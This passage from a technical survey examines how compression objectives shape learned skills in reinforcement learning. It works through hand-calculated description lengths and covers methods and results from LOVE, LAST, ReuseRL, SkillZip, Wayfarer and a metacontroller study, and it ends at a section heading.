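The example shows which of the degenerate solutions the compression term excludes. The figures below are hand calculations for the invented demonstrations AA, AB, BA and BB, not results from a paper. The last two columns also count the bits needed to write down the skills themselves, which LOVE leaves out. With three primitive actions, each action in a skill takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to write down.

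| Skills | Labels × entropy | Message per demonstration | Messages for all four | Writing down the skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | 1 × 2 bits | 2 bits | 8 bits | 24 actions, 38.0 bits | 46.0 bits |
| Routines | 2 × 1 bit | 2 bits | 8 bits | 6 actions, 9.5 bits | 17.5 bits |
| Single steps | 6 × 1.58 bits | 9.5 bits | 38.0 bits | 3 actions, 4.8 bits | 42.8 bits |

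LOVE's compression term rules out single-step skills but not whole-demonstration skills. These take exactly as many bits to transmit as the routines, because one label chosen from four carries as much information as two labels each chosen from two. The tie remains when the demonstrations are longer, as it did for the likelihood.

The full description length breaks the tie in favour of the routines, at 17.5 bits against 46.0 for the whole-demonstration skills. The second figure is higher because a set of whole-demonstration skills contains repeated copies of the same two routines. Compression favours reuse because a routine that appears in several demonstrations needs to be written down only once.

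A learner encodes the skills once but encodes a message for every recording, so only the messages take more bits as the data grow. If each of the four demonstrations occurred twice, the totals would be 54.0 bits for whole demonstrations, 25.5 for routines and 80.8 for single steps. Routines would still take 28.5 fewer bits than whole demonstrations, but that difference would be a smaller part of the total. Single steps, which took fewer bits than whole demonstrations with four recordings, would now take the most.

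Counting the bits needed to describe the skills also helps when data are scarce. If the recordings contain only AA and BB, once each, the likelihood favours whole-demonstration skills. So does LOVE's term, which is 1 bit per message for whole demonstrations and 2 for routines. But the full description is shorter with routines, at 13.5 bits against 21.0 with whole demonstrations. It would remain shorter until there were ten recordings, five of each kind, when the totals would be 29.5 bits with routines and 29.0 with whole demonstrations. By then the absence of AB and BA would be fairly good evidence that the routines don't mix.

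### What stands in for the missing term

A skill is easy to write down when it is a list of actions, but LOVE's skills are neural networks. Their length in bits depends on how one encodes the weights, and no standard encoding shows how complicated the behaviour is.

Several fixed features of LOVE replace this cost. Jiang and colleagues use networks of a fixed size and allow ten skill labels in the grid world. The part of the model that chooses actions sees only the current observation and the current label, so a skill has no memory in which to store a long list of actions. Training may also favour simple functions, although the objective does not measure simplicity.

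The demonstrations show an agent picking up three objects in a certain order, but contain no instruction stating that order. A policy cannot determine the next object from the observation alone, so whole-demonstration skills need a separate label for each order to reproduce the actions accurately. Five kinds of object give 60 orders of three different kinds, and even pairs of different kinds give 20. The limit of ten labels therefore rules out a separate label for each order, even for pairs, but leaves enough for skills that each pick up one kind of object.

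If this reasoning is right, the cap on labels and the ceiling on the loss together exclude whole-demonstration skills in this environment, without help from the message length. They would no longer do so if the policy could see the task. Suppose every recording in the four-demonstration example came with a note such as "AB". A single skill that read the note could reproduce all four demonstrations. Its message would take 0 bits, because it would need only one label, compared with 2 bits for the routines. LOVE's objective would then be misspecified, because its best solution would be this single skill, which an agent could not break into parts. Counting the length of the skills themselves would correct this, because the single skill would still have to contain 24 actions.

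A later theoretical analysis, *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), supports this reading by relating LOVE's objective to a measure of incompressibility that falls to zero if one unrestricted skill can solve every task.

### Picking up objects in new orders

The main experiment tests whether LOVE's skills help an agent learn, using a version of the object-collecting grid world from the CompILE experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained the skill learners on 2,000 demonstrations of three pick-ups each, then gave new agents tasks that required three or five pick-ups. The five-object tasks are the harder test of reuse because no demonstration collected enough objects to solve one.

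Every new agent learned with the same algorithm, a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action or skill. The network's input included an instruction naming the next object to pick up. Each task had a version with dense rewards, which arrive along the way, and one with sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end. In the sparse setting, Jiang and colleagues gradually reduced random exploration over the first 5 million steps, instead of the first 500,000.

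Agents with LOVE's skills needed fewer samples to solve new tasks than agents with skills learned by maximising likelihood alone. This difference matters most clearly when rewards are sparse. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* used the same environment but limited its tasks to two objects, because with three or more an agent without suitable skills never found the reward.

LOVE also worked in a three-dimensional version, where the agent receives images instead of a map of the grid. Images make it harder to recognise that two stretches of behaviour belong to the same skill, because the same object looks different from each direction. Most earlier work on learning skills from recordings of many tasks had used low-dimensional observations. For the three-dimensional version, Jiang and colleagues changed only the part of the network that processes observations and the ceiling on the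 reconstruction loss, which they lowered from 0.05 to 0.001.

### How much of the gain comes from compression

LOVE has a different objective from the other methods and, unlike them, relies on the three-step minimum length during training. Jiang and colleagues regard this minimum as mainly an aid to optimisation, and as a weaker assumption than a maximum length or a fixed number of segments, since useful skills almost always last several steps. But the minimum length alone removes one of the two degenerate solutions, the one that the compression term penalises in the four-demonstration example.

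To separate the two effects, they gave other methods a minimum length as well. VTA with only this constraint did not learn skills that helped with new tasks, so the constraint alone cannot explain LOVE's success. However, DDO with a minimum length matched LOVE on the tasks with three pick-ups, although DDO's objective contains no compression term. On tasks as long as the demonstrations, a likelihood method may therefore need only a sensible minimum length. The case for compression depends more on the five-object tasks, which require an agent to recombine what it has learned.

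Jiang and colleagues also used different criteria for different methods when choosing among restarts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The skills a method learns depend on its starting point, so researchers commonly train several times and keep one result. If several runs reach the same likelihood, the rule for picking one resolves what the objective leaves unspecified. Choosing the run with the shortest code, for example, would bring compression into a method trained only on likelihood. Applying this rule to every method would show how much of LOVE's advantage comes from changing the training and how much could come from selecting among runs afterwards.

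The experiments do not include CompILE as a baseline, although the grid world comes from that work. Jiang and colleagues point out that CompILE must be given the number of skills in each demonstration, while LOVE does not need it. That is a practical advantage, but testing CompILE with the correct number would have shown how close compression comes to replacing the designer's knowledge.

Finally, the demonstrations were clean. A detour or a mistaken pick-up makes a demonstration harder to describe. A learner trained to shorten its messages must then either give the mistake its own label, though the behaviour is not worth reusing, or fold it into an existing skill and accept a worse reconstruction. The ceiling on the loss determines which option the objective favours, so noisy data would make that setting more important and probably harder to choose.

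Independent researchers have since found that how much LOVE's skills help depends strongly on the environment. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* reports that these skills cut the experience needed to about 0.02% of the original amount in the two-object grid world, but only to about 73% for a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube.

### Starting from a language model's segments

In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report that LOVE may still treat a whole demonstration as one skill on hard tasks that require many steps. They attribute this to the search, because the number of ways to divide a demonstration grows exponentially with its length.

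The objective may also explain the collapse. Their skill policies receive a description of the task's goal, and their baselines, including LOVE, use the same type of transformer network. If LOVE's skills could also read the goal, one skill could in principle reproduce every demonstration with a message of zero length, as with the note in the earlier example. A better search would then make the collapse more likely.

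Their own method, LAST, first uses GPT-4, a large language model, to narrow the search. GPT-4 receives the goal and the list of actions as text, without images. It divides the demonstration into segments of at most five actions and describes each segment. LAST may then join neighbouring segments but never split one. For a task such as putting a microwaved slice of apple on a table, GPT-4 might divide 44 actions into 13 segments, which leaves a skill learner with only 12 boundaries to keep or delete instead of 43.

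The second stage maximises an ELBO together with a compression term. Fu and colleagues limit the length of the model by capping the number of skills, at 100 in their settings, and after training they keep only those that occur often enough. They also switch the compression term off at the start of training, partly because it can otherwise cause the model to treat an entire demonstration as one skill. This precaution fits the arithmetic above, since a short message does not prevent skills from being too long.

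Unlike LOVE's, the compression term used by Fu and colleagues measures the encoder's uncertainty about the skill at every time step, given the previous skill. Suppose the encoder assigns a probability of 0.1 to a switch and, if a switch occurs, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to skills 1, 2 and 3. The uncertainty is 0.35 nats if the previous skill was 1, but it should be only 0.15 nats if the previous skill was 3 (the paper gives 0.20 because of an error in one term), since a switch would probably lead back to the same skill. Fu and colleagues argue that LOVE's formula doesn't capture this difference and gives a noisier training signal for the boundaries.

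The change has a drawback. LOVE sets a label's code length by how often the label occurs in the whole dataset, so every additional skill lengthens the message. In LAST's formula, the term is zero whenever the encoder is certain, whether it keeps the current skill or switches at every step. The term can therefore guide training while the encoder is uncertain, but it cannot rank two segmentations about which the encoder is equally certain. Much of the preference for reusable pieces has to come from the initial segments and the cap on skills.

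Fu and colleagues tested the learned skills in BabyAI, a grid world with language instructions, and in ALFRED, a simulated household. The ALFRED tasks were short subtasks, such as heating or slicing an object. The table shows the average share of tasks that each method solved without further training.

| Method | BabyAI | ALFRED subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 34% | 45% |
| LOVE | 37% | 47% |
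| LAST without the compression term | 40% | – |
| LAST | 43% | 52% |

On BabyAI, removing the compression term lowers LAST's score by 3 points, half of its lead over LOVE. The differences are modest, and LAST without compression does better than the full method on two of the five groups of tasks.

The methods differed much more on full-length household tasks. Fu and colleagues trained agents on six of them, and only versions of LAST had any success on the three that took about 200 steps. LOVE did comparably well only on the shortest task, which took fewer than 50 steps. Without the initial segmentation, LAST solved the shortest task every time but failed at all the others. The language model's segments therefore mattered more than the compression term, which improved results on these tasks but was not necessary for success.

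Segments from human instructions were a poor substitute. ALFRED's annotators usually divided a demonstration into four or five steps, which is a natural way to explain a single task, but those steps were too long to combine into skills that different tasks could share.

Stronger compression was not always better either. LAST found 4 or 5 skills with a weight of 1 on the compression term, and 15 or 20 with a weight of 0.01. Average success on the ALFRED subtasks was 47.0% with 4 skills, 52.1% with 11 and 50.0% with 20. The best weight was between 0.01 and 1, but it could not be identified from the code length.

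### Charging for the skills themselves

Some later methods do count the length of the skills' own descriptions. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, apply the full two-part code to language-model agents that learn by reinforcement learning. Their method, ReuseRL, first translates each successful attempt into a sequence of simple steps such as "explore" or "take", using hand-written rules for each environment. It then builds a dictionary of phrases by merging neighbouring steps that often occur together. It keeps a merge only if this shortens the total description, which includes the definition of the new phrase.

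This kind of code again gives the routines the shortest total for the four demonstrations. ReuseRL's dictionary must always contain the single steps, and each phrase in it takes bits for its length as well as its contents. If phrases may be up to six actions long, the totals, again calculated by hand, are 72.1 bits for whole demonstrations, 45.8 for routines and 50.5 for single steps. The routines' lead over single steps shrinks from 25.3 bits to 4.8, so the details of the code matter a good deal on a dataset this small. ReuseRL itself limits phrases to four steps, which would exclude the whole-demonstration skills anyway.

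The agent then loses a little reward for each phrase it uses in a successful attempt. Xu and colleagues compare this with a plain penalty on the number of steps, which is equivalent to their method when the dictionary contains only single steps. The success rates were as follows.

| Training signal | ALFWorld, unfamiliar scenes | TextWorld-Cooking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
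| Success and a penalty on steps | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| Success and a penalty on phrases | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, results under the two penalties differ by only two of 134 scenes. The cooking game provides better evidence that reuse differs from brevity. Agents trained with the plain penalty often cooked ingredients that were already cooked. Burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 21% for agents trained on success alone and 3% for agents trained with the penalty on phrases.

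These agents learned from reward, and their penalty counts phrases but does not count the dictionary again. The comparison therefore supports rewarding reuse but does not isolate the effect of the term that LOVE omits. The data used to build the dictionary also matter. By default, ReuseRL uses the latest successes and a store of earlier ones. On the harder recipes, agents succeeded 9.0% of the time with the store and 18.5% without it, because phrases from the many easy games had displaced the patterns needed for the hard ones.

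HiSD, the method in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, excludes one-off skills more directly. It first divides recordings into labelled segments, then compresses the sequence of labels with a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol can stand for several others. The algorithm keeps a rule only if it applies at least twice, so it would remove a rule for a whole demonstration that occurred once. The recordings were also less tidy than LOVE's, and included 500 Minecraft episodes in which a trained agent wandered and repeated actions.

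## When a set of skills speeds up learning and when it slows it down

A grammar or a dictionary of phrases can show which behaviours recur in the recordings, but determining whether those behaviours help an agent learn a new task requires a measure of how hard the task is with a given set of skills. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama) proposes two such measures, neither of which depends on the likelihood of recorded behaviour.

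### Two measures of difficulty

The theory covers environments where an action always has the same result in the same state and the only reward comes at a goal. A solution to a starting state is a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. A skill specifies a sequence of actions for each state where the agent might start the skill. The simplest kind, a macroaction, is the same sequence of two or more actions regardless of the starting state.

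Learning difficulty estimates how much work it takes to learn from experience that the agent already has:

J_learn = |A| · E[d(s)].

Here |A| is the number of actions and skills, and d(s) is the number of choices in the shortest solution to starting state s. E is an average over starting states, weighted by a distribution p that reflects how much each state matters. The formula comes from value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value using the states one choice away. Each round of updates, or sweep, considers every choice in every state and spreads information about the goal back by one choice.

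Exploration difficulty estimates how hard it is to find the goal in the first place:

J_explore = E[−log q(s)],

where q(s) is the probability that an agent choosing at random solves s. Such an agent needs 1/q(s) attempts on average. Taking the logarithm before averaging gives the hardest states less influence, because an agent that has solved the easy states often finds the hard ones sooner. In the full definition, the random agent also gives up with probability δ before each choice.

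The table shows both measures for the task ABA from the four-demonstration example. The figures are hand calculations with δ = 0 and natural logarithms.

| Skills added | Choices available | Shortest solution | Learning difficulty | Exploration difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9.89 |
| Routine A | 4 | 5 | 20 | 6.81 |
| Routines A and B | 5 | 3 | 15 | 4.71 |
| Four whole demonstrations | 7 | 4 | 28 | 7.09 |
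| Copies of the single steps | 6 | 9 | 54 | 9.89 |

Adding routine A makes both exploration and learning easier. The whole-demonstration skills make exploration much easier but learning slightly harder, because the shorter solution does not quite make up for the four extra choices at every step. Adding copies of the single steps doubles the learning difficulty and brings no benefit.

The same skill can hurt on a different task. Routine A is useless for the sequence BBB, so adding it raises the learning difficulty from 27 to 36 and lowers a random agent's chance of success from 1 in 19,683 to 1 in 262,144. A still helps on average across all eight sequences of three routines, with a learning difficulty of 24 and an exploration difficulty of 8.23.

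### A limit on how much skills can help

Suppose specifying the agent's starting state takes H bits on average, and every starting state needs a different solution. A solution must then carry at least H bits on average. Each choice among |A| options carries at most log₂|A| bits, so a solution needs roughly H / log₂|A| choices on average, whatever skills the designer adds.

Incompressibility compares the information in the solutions with their length in primitive actions:

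IC ≈ H / (E[d₀(s)] · log₂|A₀|).

The subscript 0 refers to the environment without skills, and the exact formula includes a correction for marking where a solution ends. A value near 0 means the solutions share patterns that skills can exploit, while a value near 1 means they look like random sequences of actions. For the eight sequences of three routines, specifying the task takes 3 bits and writing out nine primitive actions takes 14.3 bits. The ratio is 0.21, or 0.14 with the correction.

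For macroactions in environments where no two states share a solution, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove that

J_learn with skills / J_learn without skills ≥ (|A₊| log|A₀|) / (|A₀| log|A₊|) · IC,

where A₊ is the set of actions including the skills. With A and B added, this allows the learning difficulty to fall to about 16% of its original value. The actual figure is 15/27, or 56%. High incompressibility therefore rules out large gains, but low incompressibility does not guarantee them.

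Skills that react to the state can do better than macroactions. For example, a skill that walks until it meets a wall gives the same solution for states at different distances from the wall. The solutions then carry less information, which lowers the general version of the bound.

The corresponding bound for exploration has no factor that grows with the number of skills. An agent learning from experience has to consider each extra choice in every state, whereas exploration only requires that random choices reach the goal more often. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove that some environments have sets of skills that make exploration easier but learning harder, as the whole-demonstration skills do for ABA.

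### Environments where fixed sequences hurt

In some environments, every set of macroactions makes exploration harder. Suppose an agent can move left (L) or right (R), and its task is equally likely to be any of the eight sequences of three moves. Without skills, a random agent completes each task with probability 1/8. Adding the macroaction LL raises this to 7/27 for LLL and 4/27 for LLR and RLL, but lowers it to 1/27 for the other five tasks. The average exploration difficulty rises from 2.08 to 2.71, and the learning difficulty from 6 to 7.9.

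Equal probabilities were already best for tasks that matter equally. A macroaction makes some sequences more likely and others less likely, and on a logarithmic scale the losses outweigh the gains. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove that this holds for any number of macroactions, whatever they contain, if every action sequence solves some state and states matter roughly in proportion to how often random actions solve them.

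A theorem shows that macroactions always hurt learning from experience if incompressibility is high enough. The threshold is about 0.94 with four primitive actions and 0.98 with three. A 2×2×2 Rubik's cube has three primitive actions and an incompressibility of 0.81, well below the threshold. For the cube, the theorem therefore shows only that macroactions cannot speed up learning much, not that they must slow it down.

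### How well the measures predict learning

The experiments used four environments small enough to calculate both measures: a grid with a cliff along one edge, the object-collecting grid world with two pick-ups, the 8-puzzle (sliding tiles on a 3×3 board) and the cube. Of the 32 action sets for each environment, one contained only the primitive actions, one was based on LEMMA (an earlier compression algorithm), five were variations on the LEMMA-based set, and 25 contained random macroactions. LEMMA selected no macroactions for the cube, so the researchers used its three highest-scoring candidates, which were half-turns of a face.

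The researchers ran four learning algorithms with each action set. Q-learning, value iteration and deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate values, while REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. The researchers combined J_learn and the exponential of J_explore in a weighted average, then correlated the logarithm of that average with the logarithm of the number of steps each algorithm needed to reach a set level of reward.

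| Algorithm | Cliff | Two objects | 8-puzzle | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Value iteration | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| REINFORCE | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DQN | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the weight that maximised the correlation. They also left out runs that had not converged after 100 million steps.

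The correlation is weak for the 8-puzzle. At 0.40, it accounts for only about 16% of the variation, although it rises to 0.67 if the criterion is the error in the learned values instead of the reward. Averaging 1/q(s) without taking logarithms improves three of the four 8-puzzle correlations in the table but lowers the one for Q-learning on the cube from 0.86 to 0.37. Perhaps solving easy states helps less with hard ones in the 8-puzzle, but the experiments do not test this.

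The earlier figures for LOVE's skills, which can react to the state, come from a test on all four environments.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with LOVE's skills, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| Two objects | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 64% ± 19 |
| Cube | 0.81 | 73% ± 17 |

The benefit shrinks as incompressibility rises, although the last two results are too uncertain to rank. The cliff environment has only one starting state, so a single skill can store the entire solution. The researchers counted the share as 100% whenever skills did not help, so the table cannot show whether LOVE's skills ever slowed an agent down.

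### From the bound to LOVE's objective

The theory also leads to LOVE's compression term. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama look for the skills that minimise the lower bound on learning difficulty, then simplify the bound as follows.

1. If the solutions carry enough information, the correction for marking where they end is negligible. Apart from constants, the bound is then |A₊| / log|A₊| times the entropy of the shortest solutions.
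2. If the designer fixes the number of skills in advance, the first factor is constant and only the entropy matters.
3. Nobody can list the shortest solutions in a large environment, so the recorded solutions, rewritten using the skills, take their place.
4. With few recordings, the entropy estimate would be too low. Treating each choice as an independent draw from one distribution gives n · H(p\*) plus the entropy of the solution length, where n is the average number of choices and H(p\*) the entropy of a single choice.
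5. The entropy of the length is often small enough to drop, which leaves n · H(p\*), LOVE's term.

These approximations are described as mild, but two of them affect which skills the objective favours in the four-demonstration example. The entropy of the solutions is 2 bits whether the skills are whole demonstrations, routines or single steps, because distinct solutions remain distinct when written as sequences of fixed skills. Before step 4, the objective therefore has the same three-way tie as the likelihood with a history-dependent prior. Treating the choices as independent raises the entropy for single steps to 9.5 bits.

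Step 2 removes the penalty for having more skills. Multiplying LOVE's term again by |A₊| / log₂|A₊| gives 5.0 for whole demonstrations, 4.3 for routines and 22.1 for single steps. The routines have the lowest value, which breaks the remaining tie in their favour.

A second derivation starts from the idea that good skills should leave the environment as incompressible as possible, and leads to LEMMA's objective, the average number of choices times log|A₊|. On the same data, this objective gives whole demonstrations a better score than routines, 2.8 bits against 4.6. The theory supports compression in general, but which of these skill sets it favours depends on how one simplifies the theory.

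### Rare but necessary behaviour

All these objectives use averages, which can hide a behaviour that is rare but essential. Suppose one recording in 200 contains an emergency stop. A model that gives this recording a log-probability 4 nats too low increases its average loss by only 0.02 nats. In the four-demonstration example, where the best loss is 1.39 nats, a ceiling 5% above that would allow an increase more than three times as large. In principle, the distribution p can give the emergency stop more weight than its frequency alone would, but an objective estimated from recordings loses that extra weight.

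Counting the length of the skills themselves does not help. A behaviour q that occurs r times earns its own definition only if

L(definition of q) + r · L(reference to q) < r · L(q),

where L is length. If q takes 50 tokens to write and 5 to refer to, defining it once and using it twice takes 60 tokens instead of 100. If it occurs only once, the definition and reference take 55 tokens instead of 50. Compression therefore gives no reason to make the emergency stop a skill, and a lossy method may omit it altogether.

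*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to compress skills for language-model agents. These skills are usually files of written instructions that an agent reads before a task. Agents that revise their own skills tend to keep adding warnings and procedures, and in the paper's tests the files grew to about five times their original length in five rounds.

SkillZip first uses a language model to list what a file requires, including when to use the skill, the order of the steps, exceptions to rules and the fields in the output. It then looks for the shortest version that still covers every item on the list. Because this is a hard constraint, even rules that rarely apply are kept. It also copies passages word for word if it cannot interpret them confidently.

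The compressed files were 31.2% shorter on average. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents averaged 0.577 with the compressed files and 0.570 with the full files. They scored higher with the compressed files in five of the nine model-benchmark combinations and lower in four. These averages are a weak test of the coverage requirement because a rule that the test tasks seldom trigger hardly affects them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only requirements that the language model extracts correctly.

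Coverage is harder to apply to recorded behaviour than to a revised skill file, whose rules have usually passed some check, such as feedback from trial runs. In a recording without rewards, a rare mistake can look the same as a rare but necessary action.

### Skills in practice since 2024

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama remarked in 2024 that skills had played no part in most major breakthroughs in reinforcement learning. Their examples included surpassing human performance in all Atari games, training language models on human preferences, and discovering faster sorting algorithms. One reason they gave was that skills sometimes do not help, and researchers cannot easily tell in advance when they will. Klissarov and colleagues add that discovering skills can even take more resources than solving the task without them.

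Written skills have since become common, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million of them. Skills curated by experts raised the average pass rate on its 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, although the researchers had rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Agents that wrote their own skills did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than agents without any. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain from generated skills on 56 tasks. Even curated skills can do harm. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier SkillsBench evaluation in which agents did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks.

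The size of the collection matters too. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), pass rates fell when agents had to find the right skills in a large collection instead of receiving them directly. This resembles the way extra choices slow learning in the theory. But written instructions are not options, and their success does not contradict the 2024 remark.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026), Lintunen and Machado trained an agent called Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficult exploration or long delays before reward. Wayfarer learns features of its observations that change as slowly as possible. In a building with two rooms, such a feature might have one value in each room and change only at the door. For each of five features, Wayfarer learns one option that increases the feature and another that decreases it. These options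 therefore tend to take the agent through bottlenecks that it would seldom cross by chance, whereas a compression objective favours sequences that occur often.

The table compares Wayfarer's median scores on six of the games with those of three other agents. Rainbow and IQN do not use options, and DreamerV3 learns partly from imagined experience.

| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Human |
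|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 | 1,188 |
| Solaris | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 | 12,327 |
| Beam Rider | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 | 16,927 |
| Skiing | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 | −4,337 |

Wayfarer's advantage is greatest in games that require long exploration. In Private Eye, a single option learned to reach an important object about 600 primitive decisions away. However, Wayfarer scored worse than a random agent in Skiing, and no agent scored above zero in Pitfall!.

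To measure how much the options contributed, Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without them. After 100 million frames, the full agent's median human-normalized score was 2.51 times that of the version without options, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. A version that used options only to explore, without learning when they led to reward, remained competitive in the hardest games to explore but did worse overall. When both versions explored in the same way, learning the options' values improved results only slightly. This fits the theory's prediction that skills help exploration more than they help learning from experience.

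The theory also suggests how options could speed up learning in these games. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 primitive actions. Wayfarer has 18 primitive actions and 10 options, which last five steps on average. If the agent could cover the same route by executing options 14 times, the learning difficulty would fall from 18 × 70 = 1,260 to 28 × 14 = 392. This comparison is only a rough guide because the games as tested include some randomness.

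The 2024 remark is still accurate about the breakthroughs it named, and Wayfarer's overall results match those of DreamerV3, which does not use options. But Wayfarer outperformed the other agents that learn from a single stream of play, and the comparison without options shows that options contributed substantially to its success.

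## The same training loss with a frozen and a co-trained model

Most skill learners that maximise likelihood train their skills together with the networks that carry them out. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) split the training into two stages in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They first trained an ordinary sequence model, with no skills in it, to predict the actions of goal-seeking agents. They then froze that model's parameters and trained a second network to steer it from inside. The second network learned useful skills, but it usually failed to do so when they trained both networks together with the same loss function.

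### Tasks with hidden subgoals

The first environment is a 7×7 grid world with eight coloured cells and four walls. The agent must step on the colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The colours form four fixed pairs, W, X, Y and Z, and each pair is a subgoal. Every demonstration completes three subgoals but includes no rewards and no labels for the task or the subgoals.

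In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" does the same on a 4×4 grid with four colours, each a separate subgoal. Its actions are the torques on its eight joints, so it has to learn both how to walk and where to go.

The training tasks leave out some transitions. Only Y and Z ever follow W, and each of the other three subgoals is also followed by only two others. This allows 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences of three subgoals, and the training set contains all of them. The test task in the grid world is W, X, Y, Z, W, X. It is twice as long as any demonstration, and none of its five transitions occurs in the demonstrations, so a model that fits them closely will give the test sequence a very low probability. The ant's tasks follow the same pattern, with a test of four subgoals.

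### What the first model learns

The first model, or base model, sees the observations up to step t and predicts the next action and the next observation. Its loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ [−ln p_θ(aₜ | o₁:ₜ) − λ ln p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ)],

where o₁:ₜ stands for all observations so far and λ sets how much predicting observations counts. The team used a six-layer transformer for the grid world and an eight-layer recurrent network for the ant. In both, each layer reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it.

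Knowing where an agent is heading makes its next move easier to predict. To test whether the model represents this information, Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the current subgoal from the residual stream. With four possible subgoals, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. The classifiers also assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal later in a sequence, since an agent's first steps often fit several subgoals.

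A classifier only shows that the information is present. To test whether that information could direct behaviour, the researchers trained one matrix U for each subgoal, using the true labels and leaving the base model unchanged. Each matrix changes the residual stream e at one layer by e ← e + Ue. When they switched these matrices on in the right order, the model completed the test tasks at a high rate, although it had never seen those orders. The method worked best near the middle of the network.

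### The second network and its loss

The second network, called the metacontroller, has to do the same without labels. At each time step it works as follows.

1. An encoder reads the base model's activations for the whole demonstration, including the steps still to come, and returns a mean μₜ and a variance Σₜ. It needs the later steps because an agent's goal often becomes clear only afterwards.
2. The metacontroller draws a candidate code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers, from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
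3. A switching gate βₜ, between 0 and 1, mixes the candidate with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁. At 0 the old code stays, and at 1 the new one replaces it. The gate uses only past information, so that it still works when the agent is acting and the future is unknown.
4. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ.
5. The matrix changes the residual stream at the middle layer, and the remaining layers of the base model produce the action.

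A skill here is a code that stays in place for several steps, and the gate is its stopping rule. The loss for the metacontroller's parameters φ is

L(φ) = Σₜ [−ln p(aₜ | o₁:ₜ, z₁:ₜ) + α · KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))].

The first term measures how badly the steered model predicts the recorded actions. The second is an information penalty. It is zero when the encoder returns a standard normal distribution for every demonstration, and it grows as the codes reveal more about the demonstration. The weight α scales this penalty, as β did in the weighted ELBO. Here, β denotes the gate.

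The loss discourages needless switching, although none of its terms penalises opening the gate. While the gate is closed, the candidate codes have no effect on the actions, so the encoder can return the standard normal without increasing the loss. If the gate opens, the encoder must either incur a penalty for an informative code or let a random one steer the model. Keeping a good code therefore adds little to the loss. After training, the gate stayed close to 0 or 1, and in both environments it opened almost exactly when the hidden subgoal changed.

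### Why a gap in the curve helps

To see how α affects the skills, the team plotted rate against distortion for each trained metacontroller. Distortion is the action-prediction loss, and rate is the information penalty before it is multiplied by α. Alemi and colleagues had used the same analysis for image models.

For a given α, the loss is distortion plus α times rate, so all points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope −1/α. The best solution is where the lowest such line touches the curve of achievable points. A large α gives a shallow line that touches the curve where the rate is low, while a small α gives a steep line that touches it where the distortion is low. If the curve is smooth, the point of contact moves gradually along it as α changes, and no kind of solution stands out.

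With the frozen base model, a small increase in rate at one point on the curve brought a large drop in distortion. The metacontrollers just past the drop were those whose switches matched the subgoals. Such a drop leaves a corner in the curve, where lines of many different slopes touch it. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Solution | Rate | Distortion | Loss at α = 0.05 | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 4 |
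|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one switch at the start | 4 | 10 | 10.2 | 12 | 26 |
| Frozen, one switch per subgoal | 6 | 4 | 4.3 | 7 | 28 |
| Frozen, many switches | 16 | 3 | 3.8 | 11 | 67 |
| Co-trained, one switch at the start | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 6 | 20 |

Among the three frozen solutions, one switch per subgoal has the lowest loss for every α between 0.1 and 3, so a designer would not need to choose α very carefully. The last row gives the loss if the base model can learn to act out a whole demonstration from a single code. That solution predicts the actions just as well as one switch per subgoal and uses less information, so its loss is lower at every positive α.

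When Kobayashi and colleagues co-trained both networks with the metacontroller's loss, the gap in the curve disappeared. Training still minimised the loss, but for most values of α the gate opened only once, at the very start of the sequence, which is again the whole-demonstration solution.

### What the loss prefers

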